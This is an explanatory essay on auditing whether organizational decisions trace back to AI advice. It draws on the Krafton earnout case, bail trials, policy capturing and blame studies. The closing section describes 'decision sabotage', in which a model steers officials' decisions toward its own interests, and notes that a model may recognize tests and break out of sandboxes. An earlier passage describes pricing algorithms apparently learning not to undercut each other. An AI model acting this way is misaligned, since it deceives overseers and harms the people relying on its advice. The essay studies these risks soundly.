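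ChatGPT contributed much of the plan, though perhaps less than the word "followed" suggests. The judge compared a list of recommendations with what Krafton did afterwards, but a match doesn't prove that the list was the source. Yoon circulated the draft message to fans on 4 June, after a discussion with Kim, and ChatGPT's written strategy seems to date from about a day later. The idea of appealing to fans may have been Yoon's or Kim's, or Kim may have got it from an earlier chat. Kim suggested having ChatGPT write the message, so the AI could have worded an idea that people already had.

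The Steam lockout is a stronger match because it is so specific. But Kim had complained to Maria Park on 2 June that the studio could decide on publishing and release dates without Krafton. He already wanted control over publishing, and ChatGPT appears to have told him he could get it through Steam.

The dismissal of the three leaders mattered most in court, and Kim was considering it before the first recorded chat with ChatGPT. If Krafton had banned ChatGPT in May, Kim would still have had the motive and the most damaging method.

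### Where did the push for a takeover come from?

Krafton's wish to avoid a payment doesn't by itself explain why it took over the studio, since it could have paid, bargained or waited to see how well the game sold.

The earnout is one possible source of the goal to delay the release. Krafton approved the trailer in April and turned against the release in May, and the main thing that changed in between was the forecast. Krafton executives criticized the game at a review meeting, but Kim had raised the cost of the earnout with Cleveland a week earlier. The earnout formula would have given any chief executive a reason to delay. An expert witness at the trial described the studio's operational control as the sellers' main protection against Krafton's incentive to hold back the studio's games.

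But the formula doesn't explain why Kim kept going after Maria Park told him that dismissals would probably not cancel the debt. Another chief executive with the same contract might have stopped there. Kim had his own reasons to continue. He had approved the original purchase, felt that the sellers were taking advantage of him and feared for his reputation. These reasons also explain why he might have preferred a fight to a cheaper compromise.

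ChatGPT's role is harder to judge. Its first known answer discouraged Kim, which is some evidence that it didn't simply agree with whatever he wanted. Its later strategy answered a question about what to do if talks failed, so the request already assumed a conflict. But Maria Park had presented a lawsuit as a reason for caution, while ChatGPT's strategy treated it as something to prepare for. If that made Kim more willing to risk a lawsuit, ChatGPT changed how much importance he gave to saving money relative to staying out of court. That change would be AI-originated, even though the wish to save the money was his.

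The push for the dismissals probably came from Kim, prompted by the earnout. He had them in mind before he consulted ChatGPT, he sought a second opinion right after getting one he didn't like, and he gave the final order himself. It's less certain that he would have gone as far without a plan. The judge didn't have to decide that, because Krafton had broken the contract no matter who thought of the plan.

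### What the deleted chats leave unknown

Kim admitted at the trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one with ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be hard to cancel. That answer is known only because he repeated it to Maria Park.

He wrote to her, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out". The words "now" and "starts" may mean that he had asked before and received more encouraging answers. If so, ChatGPT may have helped persuade him that he could escape the payment, and only later told him it would be difficult. The words could also loosely describe a single chat. Nobody can rerun the conversation to find out, because nobody knows what he typed.

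The origin of the takeover is uncertain for the same reason. ChatGPT suggested a task force, which had two options, a deal or a takeover. The judge doesn't say whether ChatGPT proposed both options, Kim typed them into his request, or someone at Krafton added the takeover afterwards. The surviving evidence is consistent with Kim asking "How can I take over the studio?", in which case ChatGPT only helped with the means. It is also consistent with Kim asking how to reduce the earnout and ChatGPT replying that he should take control, in which case ChatGPT supplied the aim that guided the next month.

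Kim told Cleveland about his worries on 20 May, so his basic motive existed by then, whatever the missing chats contain. But those chats could change the conclusion about almost everything that happened after 1 June.

### Why was this case unusually easy?

Krafton's opponents had the money and motive to investigate, and the court could make people answer questions. The record contained 1,538 exhibits, including 17 deposition transcripts, and six fact witnesses testified in person. Few companies would show their executives' private messages to an auditor who only wanted to know where a strategy came from.

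The decision process was also simple. One man consulted the AI and had the power to act on its answers. He asked about a particular contract, and ChatGPT replied with a titled strategy with steps that other people could later recognize. The dismissals came only six weeks after his first recorded worry. In the grocery chain, by contrast, the aim passed through several people and programs, any of which could have changed it.

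Evidence of ChatGPT's role survived partly by luck. Kim deleted the chat but had already described it to a colleague, and he sent the later strategy to Yoon, which left a copy outside his account. Auditors without access to the chats can search colleagues' messages for pasted answers or remarks such as "ChatGPT thinks", though this will find only the people who talk about using it.

The case is also unrepresentative in a way that favours human explanations. Disputes tend to reach trial when one side suspects the other of a bad motive, and a motive strong enough to provoke a lawsuit is likely to have existed before anyone used a chatbot. If a board gradually adopts an aim that an AI proposed and is content with it, nobody has a reason to sue. Such decisions may be more common than Krafton's, but they will seldom leave a public record as detailed as the trial's 1,538 exhibits.

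## What can many decisions together reveal?

The judge in the Krafton case could reconstruct a single decision because the court made people hand over their messages. An auditor without that power may still learn from repeated decisions. Suppose the grocery chain decides hundreds of times a year whether to stock a product, with an AI recommendation each time. The auditor can use patterns across those decisions to distinguish influences that look the same in any one of them. Strategic choices are much harder to study this way because an organization makes few of them.

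### How predictable are decisions once the AI's output is known?

If an observer who sees only the AI's recommendations can predict every decision, the people involved don't seem to be adding much. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this idea into a number. Their main example was autonomous weapons, because governments promise to keep a human involved without specifying how much that person must contribute. The formula is

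human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Y* is the system's output and *Z* is the action taken. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, multiply the probability *p* of each possible outcome by −log₂ *p* and add up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the observer has seen the recommendation.

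Suppose the AI recommends stocking half of the products and rejecting the other half, and managers follow 90% of both kinds of recommendation. An observer who hasn't seen the recommendations can only guess, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. After seeing them, the observer has

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

of uncertainty left. The human share is therefore about 0.47, although managers overruled the AI only 10% of the time. Entropy measures how unpredictable the decisions are, and even occasional overrides add a lot of uncertainty if nobody can tell when they will come.

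The measure, unlike an acceptance rate, takes into account how varied the recommendations are. If the AI recommended stocking 90% of products and managers still followed 90% of its advice, the human share would be 0.69. An observer could then predict most decisions without seeing the recommendations, so seeing them would help less.

The measure has two serious weaknesses. It counts all leftover uncertainty as human contribution, so managers who clicked the wrong button at random one time in ten would also score 0.47. And a manager who studied every product and independently reached the AI's conclusion each time would score zero, the same as one who approved everything unread. (So would a manager who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended, since that is equally predictable.)

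A low human share also doesn't mean that the AI's goals have replaced the manager's. In Douer and Meyer's model, a sensible person relies heavily on an accurate system that shares their priorities and less on one that doesn't. When the system was three times as good as the person at recognizing targets, the human share was below 10% if their priorities matched and 40–50% if they differed greatly. But the model assumes that people know the system's priorities. A manager who doesn't realize that the AI gives the most weight to brand image has no reason to rely on it less.

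### Testing the measure on students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model's predictions in a laboratory. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, judging from a rectangle's length whether it came from the defective batch. An automatic system displayed its own classification as a red or green square. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one, so that one group would be more accurate than the other. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one.

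| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |

In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used an accurate system that put far more weight than they did on not passing defective items. The model predicted that they would rely on it much less, with a human share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%.

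Predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the two experiments. The model therefore ranked the situations well, but it was badly wrong about less accurate students with an accurate system. These students overrated their own ability and would have made better decisions by simply following the coloured square. Much of their 46% share consisted of mistakes, so a large human share doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight.

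Each student made 100 decisions with each system, and the first 50 were mainly practice. An organization would need more decisions than that for a precise estimate. If managers follow 18 of 20 evenly split recommendations, the human share could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. If they follow 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 0.35 to 0.6. The estimate also requires people's behaviour to stay much the same throughout, which is unlikely over the years a board would take to make 20 strategic choices.

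*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers another version of the measure for single past events. In its example, an alarm goes off that, taken alone, implies a 72% chance of a real problem, but the person's own observation suggests only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, much closer to the person's figure than to the alarm's, and the formula puts the human share of responsibility at 79%. The person ignored the alarm and the problem turned out to be real, but the decision was reasonable given what they knew.

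This version corrects one of the earlier weaknesses by giving the person and the system half the credit each when their information points to the same probability. But it assumes that the person combined the information correctly, and the alarm's 72% comes from error rates that someone had to learn from many earlier cases. It is also little help in tracing goals, because the human share depends only on beliefs about the facts, and the test of whether the decision was reasonable takes the person's priorities as given.

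### What happens when the advice is hidden at random?

An organization can find out what people would have decided without an AI by hiding the AI's advice in some cases and comparing those decisions with the rest. If it chooses the cases at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including the influence of bonuses and the people in charge.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. An algorithm used the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for everyone but gave them to the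 judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them.

Because the recommendation existed in every case, researchers could check how often judges agreed with advice they had never seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the figures for 1,891 first arrests. The last three rows of the table follow from the paper's counts.

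| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the advice was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the advice was release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

The 75.5% agreement rate alone would greatly overstate the advice's influence, because judges would have made the same decision in most of those cases without the advice. Showing judges the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

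The table also explains why Imai and colleagues found that the advice had little overall effect on decisions in the same interim data. It made judges stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the changes nearly cancelled out. An AI could similarly push the grocery chain's city stores upmarket and its rural stores downmarket without changing the average price. An auditor should therefore look at averages and also compare each decision with the advice for that case.

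The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), confirmed a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, for example, the share released without paying fell from 58% to 45% when judges saw the advice. New crimes, missed court dates and time in jail didn't change, possibly because bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. Advice can therefore change decisions without changing their results, so an auditor tracing goals needs to study the decisions themselves.

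A larger trial in Utah showed a shift of similar size. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases that judges decided from files, without a hearing. Judges demanded cash bail against advice to release in 52.7% of cases when they couldn't see the advice and in 46.1% when they could.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on courts and conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They describe the Dane County trial as a null result, which is true of the accuracy of the decisions and of what happened afterwards, but the final report did find an effect on the decisions themselves. A board may also be easier to influence than a judge. Judges see many similar cases and form their own views about bail, and the algorithm gave them scores and a recommendation but no persuasive argument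 of the kind a language model can write.

To use this design for tracing goals, the grocery chain could hide the AI's recommendation for a random half of product proposals. People who didn't know which half each decision came from would then judge whether it put margin ahead of cheap food. A difference between the halves would show that the AI had changed the balance between the two goals. The auditor would still need a replay test to tell whether the new balance came from the AI's defaults or from someone's instructions.

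The comparison can also understate the AI's influence, because a manager who has read fifty recommendations may start to make the choices the system would recommend even when its advice is hidden. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the allocation of advice across cases can bias the estimated effect. The grocery chain could reduce the problem by giving advice to some stores and not others, but it would then have fewer independent units to compare.

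An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as Dane County's needs about 1,000 decisions made with the advice and 1,000 made without it. If the AI doubled the share of decisions that put margin first from 30% to 60%, about 40 of each would be enough, but a board that makes one strategic choice a year would need 80 years to make that many. Most boards also wouldn't let chance determine whether they saw the analysis of a merger.

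### Inferring priorities from past choices

Policy capturing uses someone's past choices to work out how much weight they give each consideration. The auditor lists the considerations, records how each past case scored on them, and finds the weights that best reproduce the decisions. If the grocery chain regularly drops cheap products that sell well but earn little, the fitted weight on margin will be high, regardless of its mission statement.

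People's stated priorities are often a poor guide to these weights. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, American federal courts claim to consider up to thirteen factors when deciding whether shoppers might confuse two trademarks, but seem to use only two. In an experiment on bail, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used policy capturing to compare organizations with language models. They fitted one set of weights to an organization's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if exactly opposed.

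The first organization studied was the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers described 1,000 of its rulings on the right to a fair trial using 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there had been a long delay. Ten AI models then decided the same cases. Their similarity to the court ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini to −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model from the same vendor. A firm that switches to a cheaper version of its AI could therefore get an adviser with quite different priorities.

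Weller and Barkett used GPT-5.4-mini to identify the features in each case, which may have favoured that model when it later decided the cases. This can't explain the whole pattern, because Grok 4.1 Fast, from another vendor, scored almost as high. The weights also describe the court's own decisions only roughly. Given one case with a violation and one without, the fitted formula would rank them correctly about 71% of the time.

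The second study used 1,000 old German consumer credit decisions. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, five models had similar accuracy, between 44% and 54%. But DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 5.5% of applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference.

Weller and Barkett then told the models how the bank had weighted each consideration. The models gave more weight to financial facts such as the applicant's current account, as the bank had done, but not to sex or foreign-worker status. They may have refused to discriminate, or been unable to adopt the bank's policy fully. The models' statements about their priorities were unreliable too. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, although the fitted weights showed that the models relied on it less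 than the bank did.

An auditor of the grocery chain could make the same comparison with several possible sources of goals. The stated policy and the bonus formula provide two sets of weights. The auditor can get a third by giving the AI the same product proposals without mentioning any goal. The table also shows the weights fitted to the chain's own decisions before and after it adopted the AI. All the numbers are invented.

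| | Margin | Low prices | Regular shoppers | Brand image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Bonus formula | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI, given no goal | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Decisions before the AI | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Decisions after the AI | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Before the chain started using the AI, its decisions were already slightly closer to the bonus formula (a similarity of 0.88) than to the stated policy (0.83). Afterwards, their similarity to the AI's weights rose from 0.36 to 0.77, while their similarity to the stated policy fell to 0.63. The bonus formula was still the closest match, at 0.83. The bonus probably explains why margin mattered so much, and the AI is a plausible source of the new interest in brand image. But the chain might also have hired a marketing director that month, and we couldn't tell that from the weights alone.

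Policy capturing works badly when considerations are correlated. If every product that improves the brand's image also has a high margin, managers who care only about margin will make the same choices as managers who care only about image. The auditor needs cases in which the two conflict. If there are too few, the auditor can invent some and ask managers to decide them, although people may choose differently when nothing is at stake. The results also depend on which considerations the auditor includes. If managers care about pleasing the founder and the analysis omits this, it may attribute the founder's influence to brand image.

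A common rule of thumb for this kind of analysis is to have at least ten decisions with the less frequent outcome for each consideration. With four considerations and equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the grocery chain would need about 80 decisions from before it adopted the AI and 80 from after. The human rights study had 500 rulings of each kind for its 45 features, or about 11 of each kind per feature.

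A board makes too few strategic choices to supply that many cases, but the smaller decisions that follow them might. After voting to go upmarket, the chain would make hundreds of choices about which products to drop and where to raise prices. Those choices could reveal which goals guided the strategy in practice. They wouldn't show why the board adopted it, because managers and the AI may have interpreted the strategy in ways the directors never discussed.

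### Sudden changes when an AI arrives, changes or stops

If an AI is influencing an organization's decisions, those decisions may change abruptly when the organization starts using it, when the vendor updates it or when it goes out of service. The best-known example comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms well before executives had chatbots.

Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public list showed which ones used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) identified likely users from their prices, which stations must report to a public database. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how much it changed them, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly at about the same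 time.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without them. Where only two stations competed, margins didn't change if one adopted the software but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase took around a year to appear, which suggests that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other.

An auditor could use the same approach to estimate when an organization began to rely on an AI, even if nobody kept records. But as with the hotels' pricing software, a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a new goal. The petrol stations' software seems to have found a way to raise profits that no station could have achieved alone.

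Organizations also tend to adopt AI when other things are changing. A new chief executive may bring in both an AI system and a new set of priorities. A comparison group helps to separate their effects. Suppose the grocery chain's northern stores start using an AI in March and its southern stores don't. Over the next six months, the share of new products that are premium rises from 30% to 50% in the north and from 32% to 38% in the south. The south's increase suggests that the north's share would have risen by 6 points without the AI, so the AI's estimated effect is 20 − 6 = 14 points. This works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way.

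Before-and-after studies often fail to rule out such problems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of 22 observational studies of risk scores in courts, which found small reductions in imprisonment but rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias. They also cite evidence from sentencing in Virginia that the influence of recommendations faded over time, so an auditor who looked only at the first few months might overestimate the lasting effect.

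Updates are usually more informative than adoption because the vendor chooses the date, for reasons unrelated to any one customer. If the grocery chain's decisions shifted towards premium products in the week its AI changed, while its staff, bonuses and instructions stayed the same, the AI would be the most likely explanation. The auditor could then run old requests through both versions, if the vendor still offered the old one. An unexpected outage also comes at a time the firm didn't choose, but managers may postpone decisions until the system returns.

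To detect a very large shift in decisions after a change in the AI, an auditor needs roughly 40 decisions from before the change and 40 from after. A small shift requires roughly 1,000 on each side. A trial that hides the AI's advice at random needs about as many. Petrol stations can set that many prices in a few months, but a board might not make a single strategic choice between one version of an AI and the next.

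### Do firms that share a model become more alike?

Researchers can also study rare choices by combining those of many firms. If an AI's defaults influence strategy, firms should become more similar after adopting the same model, and less similar after adopting different models where the models' defaults differ. An update to a model should also shift the strategies of all its users in the same direction at about the same time.

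Firms also make similar decisions for reasons unrelated to AI. They hire the same consultants, read the same business books and face the same recessions. If discount rivals were taking shoppers from every grocer in a region, several might go upmarket in the same year even if none of them used AI. Comparing users of different models can rule out some of these explanations, because a recession would affect both groups. It can't detect a default that all the models share, and the trendslop study found that nearly all of them favoured differentiation. To detect a shared default, researchers would have to compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, which are becoming harder to find.

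If 60% of grocers without AI advice went upmarket and 75% of those with it did, researchers would need about 150 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to make sure that the firms using AI weren't already more likely to go upmarket, for instance because they had more money to spend on both AI and the move upmarket.

Even then, the result would provide only limited information about any particular chain. Of every 100 grocers with AI advice, 75 went upmarket, and 60 would have done so without it. So the AI must have changed the decisions of at least 15 of the 75. It could have changed the decisions of as many as 40 of them if it also dissuaded 25 others who would otherwise have gone upmarket. If all we knew about a chain was that it had AI advice and went upmarket, the chance that it would have stayed cheap without the advice would be between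 20% and 53%.

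## Who gains when a decision is blamed on the wrong source?

Suppose the grocery chain's new stores lose money and the owners ask who wanted to go upmarket. The chief executive can point to the AI's memo. The vendor can reply that the chief executive asked for the memo and the board voted for the plan. The directors can say they relied on the analysis they were given. If the stores had done well, the chief executive would probably claim the idea. An auditor needs information from all of these people, but each has a reason to distort it.

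Honest witnesses can be wrong too, because people often don't know where their preferences came from.

### Do people notice what influenced them?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Critics have pointed out that position may have mattered only because people looked from left to right and preferred whatever they saw last. Even so, the reasons the shoppers sincerely gave can't have explained their choice, since the pairs didn't differ.

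AI suggestions can change people's opinions without their noticing. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about political and social questions, some with an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a later survey, the opinions of those who had the assistant had moved towards that side, but most of them hadn't noticed the slant or its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

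The participants were members of the public writing short texts, and a director who has spent thirty years selling food may be harder to influence. But the director also has to remember a meeting from months ago, after hearing the same arguments many times from colleagues. An auditor will usually do better by asking about events than about influences. For example, documents can confirm when the director first heard the phrase "most admired food brand", while asking whether it was the director's idea mostly reveals what the director now believes.

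### Presenting a choice as the algorithm's

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) named one way of misattributing a decision. People launder their agency when they hand a task to a technology or process, credit it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, and thereby obscure their own responsibility for what follows. Laundering is wrong because it blocks other people's demands for an explanation. A company that says "We told the software to do this, and we'll answer for it" has delegated a task without laundering its agency.

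The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a statistical score of how much their pupils' test results had improved. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check them. Several teachers and their union sued. In 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and the district later settled.

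The scores came from software, but people at the district decided to use them and chose what would happen to teachers who scored badly. The district, not an algorithm, set the goal of removing 85% of the teachers whom the scores rated ineffective. A teacher told only "Your score was too low" would have learned nothing about the people who made those decisions.

In this case a dated policy was enough to show where the goal came from. When the technology is a chat assistant, the best evidence is usually the person's request and what they did with the answers they didn't want. In the grocery chain's case, "The AI recommended going upmarket" would be accurate but misleading, because the AI had also suggested cutting costs. An auditor can also look at how the chief executive treated other AI advice, because someone who overrules the system whenever it is inconvenient can't easily claim to have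 had no choice when its advice matched what they wanted.

### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite error is to blame a person for what an automated system did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

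Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened automatically and then stuck. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Misled about how much water the reactor held, they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and part of the core melted. Many early accounts blamed human error.

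The operators did make a serious mistake, but a presidential commission found that poor training, unclear procedures and the control room's design had contributed to it. It also found that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and that the operators there had cut back the cooling too. When different people make the same mistake with the same equipment, the equipment and the training explain the mistake better than carelessness does.

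An auditor who suspects a crumple zone should therefore work out what the person could see, how long they had, and whether they had the authority to stop the system. It also helps to find out what others in the same job did. Suppose the grocery chain's pricing software applies thousands of price rises under one junior manager's name. If the manager had to approve 400 an hour, and every previous holder of the job approved nearly all of them, the auditor can learn little from the name in the log beyond who was on duty.

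Both errors can happen in one organization. Senior people who chose a system can blame it for the strategy, while the company blames a junior employee for failing to catch the system's mistakes.

### How do outsiders divide the blame?

Owners, journalists and juries have to judge such cases without having been there. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in Britain and the United States on how people do this. Participants read a short story in which a human and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated how far each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings for five versions of the story, each read by about 50 to 85 people.

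| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

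The second and third rows matter most for tracing goals. In one the human set the goal, and in the other the AI did, to gain more influence over society. The ratings hardly differ, so participants seem to have cared little about who chose the goal once the AI had chosen the criminal method.

The second and fifth rows show another bias. In both, one party gives a harmless instruction to make money and the other decides to break the law. A human who gave that instruction scored 51 for causing the losses, while an AI that gave it scored 27. If people judge business decisions the same way, they will tend to overlook an AI that supplied a goal when a person worked out how to pursue it. Roles are divided in roughly this way when a board adopts an aim from an AI-drafted memo and its managers carry it out.

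The ratings also depended on which parties the story included. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause, and ratings of the human user fell while ratings of the AI barely changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the human had asked only for money, this change lowered the human's causal rating from 51 to 25 and blame rating from 50 to 28. The human had done the same thing in both versions, and participants did not have to divide a fixed total among the parties, so they could have left the human's ratings unchanged.

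A chief executive could benefit from misplaced blame without lying. Describing the grocery decision as the work of the vendor, the language model, the summarizing tool and the board software will probably make the chief executive seem less responsible than describing it as the work of "the AI".

The experiments are limited in two ways. Participants knew exactly what everyone had done, unlike people judging real disputes. And hacking a bank is a crime no matter whose idea it is, while choosing a grocery strategy breaks no rule, so people would have to judge it on other grounds.

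An earlier study of lawful decisions found a smaller difference between people and machines. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with about 200 Americans each, using real defendants' records from Florida. In the first experiment, an AI or a human adviser told a judge whether to grant bail, and the judge always followed the advice. In the second, the AI or a human judge made the decision alone. Each participant saw eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human, and rated statements about responsibility on a seven-point scale.

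Participants held AI and human advisers about equally responsible for causing the outcome and blamed them about equally. But they were more willing to say that a human, rather than an AI, had the task of protecting the defendant's rights and the authority and skill to do it. They also praised human judges more than AI judges, though they praised human advisers no more than AI advisers.

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, by contrast, a human who decided to hack received a blame rating of 94, and an AI that made the same decision received 74. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Participants in the bail study assigned little blame to anyone, which left less room for a difference. In their first experiment, Lima and colleagues also asked only about the adviser, not the judge who took the advice, so their results can't show how people would split responsibility between the two. Attitudes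 toward AI may also have changed since 2021.

Neither study supports treating public opinion as evidence of where a goal came from. The ratings depended on who broke a rule, who seemed free to choose and how many parties were named in the story. Auditors should therefore establish the sequence of events before asking anyone who was responsible.

### The school in Minab

The dispute over a February 2026 air strike shows how hard it is for outsiders to trace a decision to its source without the records. The strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

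The public accounts come from parties with different things to lose:

- *The press.* Reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).
- *The Pentagon.* It had not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.
- *Palantir.* The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
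- *Anthropic's chief executive.* Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike, if any. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

All of these statements could be true. If someone entered an old description of the building, the software may have processed it correctly, an officer may have trusted the result too much, and a human may still have given the order. Whether the software was at fault is a separate question from whether people relied on it too much.

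The same facts also fit both errors described above. If commanders had set a pace that nobody could check properly, blaming the AI would hide their choice. If an officer had only moments to review the target, blaming that officer would protect everyone who designed the process. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each review took, because many people may have worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

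An investigator would need to know who first listed the building as a target, how old the images were, and what Maven displayed about it. They would also need to know who gave and received the warnings, how long the approving officer had to decide, and whether Claude produced any text about this target. The military presumably holds most of those records. Amodei's answer suggests that even the company that trained Claude can't reconstruct the model's part in the decision. Outsiders can only guess who was at fault until someone with access publishes the sequence of events.

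### What if the AI has aims it doesn't disclose?

In the cases so far, people blame the AI or hide behind it. A more speculative possibility is that a system steers decisions towards an undisclosed aim of its own. "Aim" here means only that the system's outputs consistently push towards a result that nobody asked for and that is missing from its stated reasons.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* lists "decision sabotage" as one of eight ways its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe. In this scenario, a model that shapes the information reaching senior government officials would use that position to influence important decisions in favour of its own interests. Anthropic thought the model would have to act often, across many conversations, without being obvious enough to raise concern.

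Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking the risk was small. It gave the most weight to its tests, which had found no consistent tendency in the model to behave this way. It gave moderate weight to governments' caution in adopting new technology, and little to monitoring, because it can see much less of what happens in a government than in its own offices. Overall, it rated the risk from all eight pathways as "very low but not negligible".

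METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument with access to passages omitted from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the overall rating but only "mostly" agreed about government decisions. They objected to the strongest of the three reasons because they doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to rule out the tendency, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. They also said they would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

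The rating has since become less reassuring. In April, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The latest rating, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, was again "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

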